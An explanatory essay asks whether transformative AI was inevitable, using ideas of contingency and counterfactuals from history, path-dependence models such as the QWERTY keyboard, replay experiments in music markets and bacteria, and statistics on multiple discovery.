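# Was Transformative AI Inevitable? Chance, Choice and Necessity in How AI Gets Built

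## What would it mean for AI to be inevitable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as understanding language, recognising objects or writing software. Since about 2012, most of its progress has come from neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Companies have trained these networks with more and more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Several of these companies hope to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

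People disagree about how much of AI's development was bound to happen. Some think the economic rewards and the underlying science would have led to much the same machines whoever did the work. Others think a handful of people, firms and accidents determined what was built, and that the result could easily have been different. Historians and biologists had the same argument long before AI, about wars, revolutions and the evolution of animals, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

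An outcome is *contingent* if small changes in earlier events would have changed it. A marriage is contingent, for example, if the couple met only because one of them stopped to tie a shoelace, missed a train, and sat beside the other on the next one. An outcome is *inevitable* from a given date if almost every way events could have gone from then leads to it. An ice cube on a kitchen table in July will melt whether or not somebody draws the blinds. An outcome is *overdetermined* if it has several independent causes, each enough to bring it about, as when someone wakes at seven because she set two alarm clocks, either of them loud enough to wake her.

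An overdetermined outcome, one with several causes that would each be enough to produce it, is hard to prevent but not quite inevitable. *The (Im)possible Ways of History* (Bakaiev, 2019) discusses the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in June 1914, which set off the crisis that led to the First World War. Six armed assassins were waiting, but the earlier attempts failed, and Gavrilo Princip got his shot only because he happened to run into the archduke afterwards. The causes also have to be independent. Two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket will both stop if a fuse blows, and ten laboratories working towards the same machine give less insurance than their number suggests if they all buy their chips from one supplier.

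### Degrees of sensitivity

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats inevitability as a matter of degree, not as all or nothing, as everyday speech does. Most later writers on the subject start from her account. As Maar (2014) explains in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, an event is necessary (Ben-Menahem's word for inevitable) if its cause would lead to the same type of event under a range of different background conditions. It is contingent if the same cause could lead to very different events under conditions that are much alike. Necessity is thus insensitivity to earlier conditions, contingency is sensitivity to them, and most of history lies somewhere between. Death is at the necessary extreme, since every course that a life can take leads there. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, gives an example near the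 contingent extreme, Arthur Eddington's measurement, during the solar eclipse of 1919, of how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Worse weather that day would have prevented the measurement.

Maar contrasts two historians' conclusions about how much a particular leader mattered. Diane Kunz concluded that the United States would have fought much the same war in Vietnam had President Kennedy lived, while Mark Almond concluded that the Soviet Union would have lasted longer under a more cynical leader than Mikhail Gorbachev. If both are right, American escalation depended fairly little on who held office, and the Soviet collapse depended on it heavily. The difference may lie partly in how a society makes its decisions. In *Contingency and History* (2022), Sterelny names command-and-control institutions as one important source of contingency, and processes that run through a whole population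 within fairly stable institutions as a source of robustness. A general's order is an example of the first, and a price set by thousands of buyers and sellers is an example of the second.

Whether AI was inevitable depends on whether the histories close to the actual one also contain it, not on whether the laws of physics fix the future. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, imagines two deterministic worlds, where each state of the world allows only one later state. Histories that start out almost alike drift further and further apart in the first world and draw together in the second. A historian in the first world would rightly call its events contingent, even though every one of them had a cause that made it happen.

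### Replaying the tape

The best-known picture of contingency comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result. One of his examples was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate (the group that includes all animals with backbones), which survived a great die-off in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Gould thought the survivors might have been lucky rather than better adapted. In a replay, *Pikaia* might die out, and vertebrates, including people, might never evolve.

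Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, found two different ideas in Gould's picture. One is that the same start can lead to different outcomes. If the same animals were put in the same environment twice, different ones might survive. The other is that the outcome depends on what came before. This isn't true of a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position doesn't show where it started. Living things carry traces of their history. Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have the remains of a pelvis. Beatty also combined the two ideas into one definition: a sequence of events is contingent when the earlier states were necessary for the outcome but did not guarantee it.

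On the strongest claim of inevitability, both ideas are false. Every replay from the world of, say, 1950 would end in transformative AI, and so would replays from quite different versions of 1950. One weaker claim is that AI follows in nearly every replay from the actual 1950, but that history would have gone differently if nobody had invented the transistor.

Gould sometimes describes replaying from an identical start and sometimes from one with a small alteration. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues for the identical start, and his reason also applies to the history of technology. Deleting an inventor from history and seeing what changes shows how much depended on her. A claim of contingency also requires knowing how easily she might have been missing in the first place, which the deletion doesn't show.

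Biologists have replayed evolution on a small scale with bacteria, but nobody can rerun human history, so the historical cases rest on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had some event gone otherwise. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed these as a parlour game. Ben-Menahem (2016), in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, replies that they make objective claims, which evidence can confirm or disconfirm. Maar illustrates how with the work of Giselle Byrnes, who asked what would have become of New Zealand if Maori chiefs and the British Crown had not signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. Byrnes compared four possible outcomes with the records. The Crown could not afford an invasion. There was little sign that France or the United States could, or wanted to, control large areas. A wholly independent Maori New Zealand seemed improbable because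 the country was so rich in resources and many tribes had already expressed a wish for British law. That left British rule in some areas and Maori rule in the rest. Such records are evidence, though much weaker than an experiment. Virmajoki thinks philosophers have worried too much about which event to change and too little about the harder problem of tracing what follows from the change.

### The description and the date

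Whether an outcome counts as inevitable depends heavily on how specifically it is described. Bakaiev compares two descriptions of the First World War. A war between the European powers at some point early in the twentieth century had many possible causes, such as nationalism, imperial rivalry and the conflict in the Balkans. A war starting on 28 July 1914 had far fewer. The more specific the description, the less overdetermined the event. Similarly, Eddington's own eclipse measurement depended on the weather of one day, but other astronomers could have made the measurement at later eclipses.

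The arrival of AI can be described very specifically or very loosely. "OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November 2022" would have been false if the release had slipped by a week. "Some company releases a popular chatbot in the 2020s" could still have been true if a great many things had gone differently, and "somebody, some day, builds a machine that can hold a conversation" could have been true under even more changes. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI was inevitable, because they have different descriptions in mind. When someone claims that a scientific development was inevitable, the philosopher Kinzel asks how different from the actual one an alternative has to be. The question is useful because almost anything is inevitable under a loose enough description, such as "computers get better at something".

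A claim that AI was inevitable also needs a starting date, since someone can consistently think that AI was wide open in 1950 and close to settled by 2020. Bouterse illustrates the importance of the date with the science of 2065. Someone who thinks that science depends on its past would say that the content of that science was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because by 2015 scientists had already passed by many paths that were open a century earlier. An inevitabilist would reply that there were few such paths, or that most of them led to the same place.

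People can disagree about which alternatives to count in "almost every way events could have gone". Bouterse counts an alternative as historically possible if it is consistent with the historian's description of the time and place. By this test, Franz Ferdinand could have survived the attempt on his life, but Julius Caesar could not have worn a wristwatch, even though no law of physics prevented it. A nuclear war in 1962 was also historically possible, and it might have delayed AI for a very long time. Most people who call AI inevitable exclude such catastrophes without saying so, which makes their claim less clear.

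### Five questions in one

"Was AI inevitable?" runs together at least five questions:

- whether anyone builds transformative AI at all;
- when they build it;
- who builds it, meaning which people, companies and countries;
- what form it takes, for example how it learns and how far it acts on its own;
- what results from it, above all for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

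One of these questions can have a nearly certain answer while another depends on chance. Suppose two firms are each a month from finishing the same machine. It is then nearly certain that the machine will be built, and almost as certain when, but which firm finishes first may depend on whether one engineer falls ill. A good argument about one question also doesn't settle the others. Even with strong evidence that somebody would have built advanced AI eventually, we could conclude very little about whether it will do what people want.

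### A measure of contingency

Contingency can also have a number. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, start from some event and some lasting state of affairs that it affects. Call T the time for which the state lasts, given the event, and ΔT the part of that time which would have been missing without the event. Then

Contingency = ΔT / T

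The result is 1 if the state would never have existed without the event and 0 if the event made no difference to how long it lasted. The two companion measures are persistence, which is T itself, and significance, which is ΔV / ΔT, the average value per year of the extra time, where ΔV is all the value that the event adds. When the three measures are multiplied together, the durations cancel, leaving ΔV.

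Suppose that some decision brings advanced AI two years forward, and that AI then stays for good. The share of AI's existence that is due to the decision depends on how far ahead one looks:

| Period, counted from the earlier arrival | Years with AI, given the decision | Years with AI, without it | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 100 years | 100 | 98 | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 998 | 0.2% |

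The decision adds the same value in every row, although it looks important over a decade and trivial over a millennium. If each extra year with AI is worth one unit, the product is 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2 in the top row and 1 × 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 in the bottom one, because 20% of a decade and 0.2% of a millennium are both two years.

The example assumes that AI was coming anyway. Where that is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues use expected durations, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose that without the decision there is a 1% chance that nobody would ever have built AI, and a 99% chance of the two-year delay. Over a thousand years, the expected time with AI without the decision is 0.99 × 998, or about 988 years. The decision now accounts for about 12 years instead of 2, and its contingency rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. About 10 of those 12 years come from the 1% chance that AI is never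 built, so a small doubt about whether AI comes at all can matter more than when it comes.

A measure based on duration is a poor guide to what form AI takes and what results from it. A decision might not change when advanced AI arrives but still determine which of two designs the world uses for the next thousand years. Its contingency is 0 if the state of affairs is "advanced AI exists" and 1 if it is "AI of this design exists". MacAskill and colleagues also give a version that uses value instead of time, ΔV / V, the share of the state's total value that is due to the event. This version captures a change for better or worse even when AI arrives on the same day and lasts just as long.

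### Chance and ignorance

Suppose someone tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with her hand. The coin has already landed one way up, so a bystander who puts the probability of heads at one half is stating a credence, a measure of how strongly he believes something. On the usual reading of quantum physics, no fact available now would settle whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, so the probability of decay is an objective chance, one that belongs to the world. A forecaster who gives even odds on some outcome of AI, such as the success of alignment, may be describing an outcome that is still open or one that is already settled but unknown to the forecaster.

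### Modern AI in dates

- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design behind later language models.
- 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2025–26: AI companies sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision.

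## Can small accidents decide which outcome wins?

The effect of an early accident can fade or grow as a process goes on. If a coin comes up heads on its first ten tosses, heads will make up about 75% of the first 20 tosses but only about 50.05% of the first 10,000. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives an example in which the effect grows. Cars come to an island all at once, and no law sets which side of the road to use. A few drivers pick the left, perhaps because a dog ran out on the right. Others follow, and before long the whole island drives on the left. A process like this, whose result depends on the order and accidents of its early steps, is called *path dependent*.

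### A model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this idea into a model of two competing technologies, A and B, best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer takes whichever is worth more to her at that moment and keeps it. The important assumption is increasing returns, meaning each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

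Suppose that A-fans value A at 15 and B at 10, that B-fans do the reverse, and that each earlier adopter adds 2 to a technology's value. If A is two adopters ahead, its lead is worth 4 to a B-fan. That doesn't make up for the 5 he would lose by giving up his favourite, so he still buys B. If A is three ahead, its lead is worth 6, and he buys A. So does everyone after him, and each purchase widens the lead. The market has locked in. In general this happens once

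lead > natural preference / value added per adopter

which here is 5 / 2 = 2.5, so a lead of three is enough.

Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, as in a game between two gamblers who start with three coins each and play until one of them is broke. If A is ahead by *d*, its chance of taking the market is (3 + *d*) / 6:

| A's lead | Next A-fan buys | Next B-fan buys | A's chance of taking the market |
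|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | 100% |
| 2 | A | B | 83% |
| 1 | A | B | 67% |
| 0 | A | B | 50% |
| −1 | A | B | 33% |
| −2 | A | B | 17% |
| −3 | B | B | 0% |

If three A-fans arrive first and three B-fans follow, A gets all six sales, but if the B-fans come first, B gets all six. The first buyer moves A's chance of winning from 50% to either 67% or 33%, and the market locks in after nine buyers on average.

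The better technology can also lose. Suppose the B-fans value B at only 13. A now needs a lead of only two to win over the B-fans, while B still needs a lead of three to win over the A-fans, so A's chance of winning rises to 3/5. Buyers as a group would be better off if everyone had A, but B still wins two times in five.

Without increasing returns, the effect of early luck on market share fades. If adoption doesn't change a technology's value, A-fans always buy A and B-fans always buy B. Each technology's share then approaches half, typically coming within about 5 percentage points after 100 buyers and half a point after 10,000. If adoption lowers the value, the technology with fewer buyers becomes more attractive, so the gap can't grow large. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

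With increasing returns, someone who knows everything about the buyers except their order can be certain that one technology will take the whole market but have no idea which. The outcome is therefore inevitable if described as one technology winning, but contingent if described as a particular technology winning. The model doesn't require objective chance, because Arthur defines small events as those outside the observer's knowledge. Someone who knew the buyers' order could predict the winner.

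Lock-in is also hard to undo. Once A is ten adopters ahead, its lead is worth 20 to a B-fan, who gives up only 5 by choosing A, so a subsidy on B of less than 15 would not change anyone's choice.

The model assumes that buyers can't wait, that sellers can't cut their prices, and that buyers don't try to guess what others will choose later. According to Arthur's 1989 article, such guesses can make lock-in worse. The model also assumes that the benefits of adoption keep growing. If they level off, both technologies can survive. So the model shows that accidents can decide a market under certain conditions, but we need historical evidence to tell which markets meet them. Arthur suggested cars as one case. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, large manufacturers switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Some researchers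 suspect that something similar happened with the chips that run AI.

### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous case is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes spent years moving the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce the clashes. Remington, an arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. By 1880 the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters with no typebars to jam. Some had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

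QWERTY won anyway, and David's explanation begins with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices already had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a machine was getting cheaper, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

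David compares the typists' decisions to draws from an urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next is two in three. In this simple version, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With stronger feedback, one colour's share approaches 100%, as QWERTY came to dominate keyboards.

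David also thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in a series of articles, and in a popular version, *Typing Errors*, in the magazine *Reason* in 1996. Dvorak was himself the Navy's time-and-motion expert during the war, so the experiments were hardly independent. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists who got extra practice.

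Laboratory evidence also supports them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments from 2009 in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. That counts against the idea that people easily get stuck with something worse, although a laboratory market lasts only hours and its participants haven't spent years learning to type.

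The economist Neil Kay has supported both sides. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and simple computer searches to test claims about the keyboard's origins, and concluded that the results strongly favoured David. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) argued that QWERTY and its national versions, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient answers to the technical problems of their day. Both conclusions could be right, since a layout that suited the machines of the 1870s could have stayed in use after those machines were replaced.

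Whether QWERTY is inferior and whether it won by accident are separate questions. If the layouts were all about equally good, buyers had little reason to prefer one, and chance could more easily determine which one won. The evidence that QWERTY is much worse is weak. David's argument that another layout could have won is stronger, because QWERTY's early lead was small and its competitors were already on sale. But the typewriter industry developed only once, and nobody knows how often QWERTY would win if history were rerun from 1880.

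### Eight charts for the same songs

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the same market more than once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and the random assignment gave the worlds similar audiences.

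The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose independently. They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

Even without influence, two groups of listeners will differ somewhat by luck. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent listeners into two groups, a thousand times, and measured how much each song's share of downloads differed between the groups. In both runs, the eight worlds differed from each other more than these groups did, and the differences between worlds were larger in the second run than in the first. Popular songs also got a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller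 one, in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

In an experiment with 12,207 participants, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results to the original experiment with a quite different pool of participants.

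These experiments show directly that the same start can lead to different winners, which a single history cannot show. The effect had limits, because quality kept the best songs away from the bottom of the chart. It is harder to say how much of this applies to technology. Advertising and reviews make social influence stronger in real markets than it was on the website, but buyers of engines or computer chips can measure how well they perform, so they have less need to copy other people.

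### Bacteria from the freezer

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor, and biologists have kept them growing under identical conditions. The liquid they live in contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to feed on it. That population was still the only one after 30 years, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018).

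This might have been the result of one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the twelve populations at any time, or earlier mutations with other effects might have made it easier for citrate use to evolve. Lenski's group had regularly frozen samples of every population, so in 2008 Zachary Blount and colleagues tested this by thawing bacteria from different dates and letting them evolve again. If the cause was a single rare mutation, samples of any age should have been equally likely to evolve citrate use. Citrate use did evolve again, though rarely, and it came from the later samples and not from the original ancestor, so the population's history had made a difference.

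The twelve flasks started the same but had different outcomes, and what happened in the thawed samples depended on their past. These are the two ideas that Beatty found in Gould.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, doubt that citrate use is as contingent as this makes it look. In earlier experiments, they and their colleagues grew *E. coli* where citrate was the main food left, and citrate users evolved within weeks. Lenski's bacteria got fresh sugar every day, so they had much less to gain from using citrate. The same outcome can therefore be very rare in one environment and almost routine in another, even for the same species.

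Later studies have found both repetition and contingency. *E. coli* populations that spent a long time without fresh food evolved in very similar ways, according to *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024), although many of their mutations were useful only after certain others had occurred. In viruses, *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) found that evolutionary history affected the genes but not the traits they produced, so the result looks contingent in the DNA but repeatable in how well the viruses grew.

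Even twelve replays give little information about exact probabilities. One success in twelve is consistent with a true frequency of anything from well under 1% to more than a third. We have only one human history, and modern AI appeared in it. By the same statistics, one success in one try is consistent with a true frequency of anything from a few per cent to 100%, so the fact that AI exists is weak evidence that it was inevitable. Historians can't rerun history from 1950, but the sudden death of a leader or a scientist sometimes gives them a rough substitute for an experiment.

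### Why the past looks inevitable

Where experiments are impossible, people have to judge how easily things could have gone differently, and they do this badly. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. A visitor to just one of the Music Lab worlds would have seen a clear favourite and could easily have put its success down to its quality. The visitor would have had to compare that world with the other seven to see how much was luck. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, and the more predictable the winner looks afterwards.

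Experts have the same trouble, and their theories can make it worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, moments when history supposedly almost took a different course. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reports that they tended to reject a close call if it threatened their favourite explanation of the past. They were much more willing to accept one if it helped them defend a failed forecast, since they could then say they had almost been right. The experts who most liked simple, settled answers did both more than the rest.

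Asking people to imagine the alternatives is an obvious remedy, but it can lead to the opposite mistake of giving too much probability to too many of them. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) had experts think through particular what-if scenarios, and many were surprised by how plausible the scenarios came to seem. The more effort the experts put into alternative histories, the more they risked making this mistake.

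Suppose a historian thinks there was a 20% chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in war. Someone then asks her to estimate separately the chances of a war starting with a sunken ship, a plane shot down, a false radar alarm and a disobedient officer. Each story seems believable once it has some detail, so she gives each one 10%. Those estimates add up to 40%, twice her first answer, although she has learned nothing new about the crisis.

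These findings suggest that a confident feeling that an outcome was inevitable, or that it was contingent, is weak evidence, since it depends partly on whether someone has just been thinking about what happened or about what might have happened instead. They don't show whether any particular outcome was contingent. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking the question both ways and adjusting the answers until they agree. For AI, that would mean estimating the chance that something like today's language models would have appeared by now, separately estimating the chance of each way they might not have, and revising the numbers until they add up to 100%.

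## What does it prove that inventions are so often made more than once?

Sometimes two people solve the same problem independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of evolution by natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus. Sociologists call these cases *multiple discoveries*, or multiples, and many people take them as evidence that discoveries are inevitable. The argument is that if Darwin had drowned on his voyage, the world would still have got the theory from Wallace. The AI company Mechanize has made the same argument about AI.

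### Collecting the cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a paper listing 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. The writer Kevin Kelly says in *Convergence* (2010), a chapter of his book on technology, that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. They found five men with a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and six who said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. They asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

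In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton reported that he and his colleague Elinor Barber had closely examined 264 multiples. He also pointed out that the theory of multiples was itself a multiple, since many people had come upon it, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones that only one person makes are the ones that need explaining. He reasoned that scientists often abandon a problem when someone else publishes the answer. Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he sometimes dropped a set of questions after seeing several other authors take them up. Brooke explains that Merton also saw evidence in how much scientists care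 about being first, since they would have little reason to hurry if they didn't expect someone else to get there.

On this view a genius still matters, but mainly by making discoveries happen sooner. Merton thought other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, though it would have taken many of them.

### How similar are the "same" inventions?

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Sources disagree about who arrived first. Kelly says Gray arrived three hours before Bell, while Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, says Bell arrived a few hours before Gray. The legal fight cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879. Kelly thinks telephone lines would have crossed the United States whoever won, since at least three other people had built working models years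 earlier. But Potter found Gray hard to classify, because his work could count as a serious attempt to develop a telephone or only as a description of one. The case is good evidence that somebody would have built a telephone, but weaker evidence that Gray would have had a practical one on sale as early as Bell did.

The match was closer with aluminium. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out how to make the metal cheaply by dissolving aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Kelly puts the two discoveries within about a month of each other. Both men used the same chemistry, so losing either of them would probably have made little difference to when aluminium became cheap.

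The match is often much looser. Kelly cites a history of the light bulb that lists 23 inventors before Thomas Edison. Their bulbs had different filaments, wires and bases, and Kelly concludes that the electric light bulb was inevitable but no particular bulb was. Potter counts the transistor as a multiple partly because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own. Yet Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have made his version work with the materials of the time. Kelly gives stronger evidence, reporting that two German physicists in Paris independently invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did.

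Small differences in the form of a discovery can also matter a great deal. During the Second World War, secrecy kept nuclear energy teams apart. The historian Spencer Weart found that six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each worked out the four-factor formula, which helps physicists calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will keep going. But as Kelly reports, the teams wrote it differently, made different assumptions and gave it different weight. Four largely ignored it as mere theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of those later built the bomb. So the formula was overdetermined, but its use depended on the team.

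### How many discoveries does everyone miss?

Even a very long list of multiples doesn't show that most discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained multiples by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples will have two or three hands on them, and others will have none. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found that a similar model was a good fit for 1,546 cases from several lists of multiples.

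The model uses the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often a rare event happens when there are many independent chances for it. Suppose a discovery is ripe, meaning that its prerequisites exist, and that on average *m* people would make it independently over some period. The probability that exactly *k* people make it is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The chance that nobody makes it is therefore e^(−m). In Price's orchard *m* is 1, because there is one person for each apple.

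| Average number of discoverers, *m* | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If *m* is 1, multiples would make up 42% of the discoveries that anyone makes, yet people would miss 37% of the discoveries that were ripe. A historian wouldn't notice the missed ones, because biographies and notebooks don't describe discoveries that nobody made.

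The model also weakens Merton's claim about single discoveries. With an *m* of 1, 37% of ripe discoveries have exactly one discoverer by chance alone, even if nobody gives up because a rival succeeded first. Such discoveries need no special explanation. Kelly takes Simonton's result to mean that who discovers what is essentially random. That may be right, but it wouldn't make the inventions inevitable. In the model, 37% of the apples stay unpicked even though any of the 1,000 people could have picked them.

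Merton himself saw part of the problem when he wrote that lists of multiples contain the scientists who succeeded, while we usually don't know how many others tried and failed. For example, several groups tried to make ammonia using high pressure and metal catalysts, but Potter notes that only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. Merton therefore warned against funding just one or a few groups to avoid duplicated work. Suppose 300 scientists work on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it. Then *m* is 3, and the chance that nobody solves it is 5%. If a funding agency cuts the number of scientists to 100, *m* falls to 1 and the chance of failure rises to 37%.

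When several people make the same discovery, others are also more likely to notice it. Merton pointed out that scientists have often ignored a published result until someone else found it again.

### How often researchers duplicate each other

Famous examples can't show how common duplication is, because people collect them for being duplicates. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that start from a whole field or a broad sample instead.

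The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed mathematicians and scientists in 1966. Of those who answered, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was about half finished, this implies that around 2.5% of projects were beaten to their result. Hill and Stein (2020) found a similar rate in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers in that field usually submit their results to a confidential database before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had done the same work. This happened for 2.9% of proteins.

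Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013, US law gave a patent to whoever invented something first, and the patent office had to decide between competing claims. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) counted 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from a similar period, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

He then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% each year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody does falls to 12%. The calculation assumes the yearly chance stays the same, although it could rise as knowledge builds up around the gap or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

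Important ideas are probably closer to the 10% case, because more people work on them. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer got 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly secure but the branches and twigs are not. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people look for them.

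Potter's results fit this pattern. He took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each one. In 105 cases he found more than one plausible description or serious attempt, and in 72 cases, or 38%, more than one success or near-success. That share is far above Clancy's 2–3%, though Potter's count can include rivals who worked years earlier. It is also well short of what Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* claims, which is that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

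In the Poisson model, a 38% share of multiples corresponds to an *m* of about 0.9, which would mean that people missed about 41% of possible inventions if all were equally easy to find. This figure is a rough illustration and could be too high or too low. Some inventors stopped when they heard of a rival's success, so the true *m* may be higher and the missed share lower. But some inventions are much harder to think of than others, and the hardest are the most likely to be missing from any list, so the missed share may instead be higher. Different versions of the model can fit the same record of multiples but give different estimates of how many discoveries nobody made.

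### Shared knowledge and missing prerequisites

Two discoveries of the same thing are strong evidence of inevitability only if they were independent, and often they weren't. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, which makes it tougher, but Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Darwin and Wallace discovered natural selection separately, but both did so after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. If Malthus hadn't written it, both might have taken longer. But Kelly thinks other naturalists would have discovered natural selection even without Malthus.

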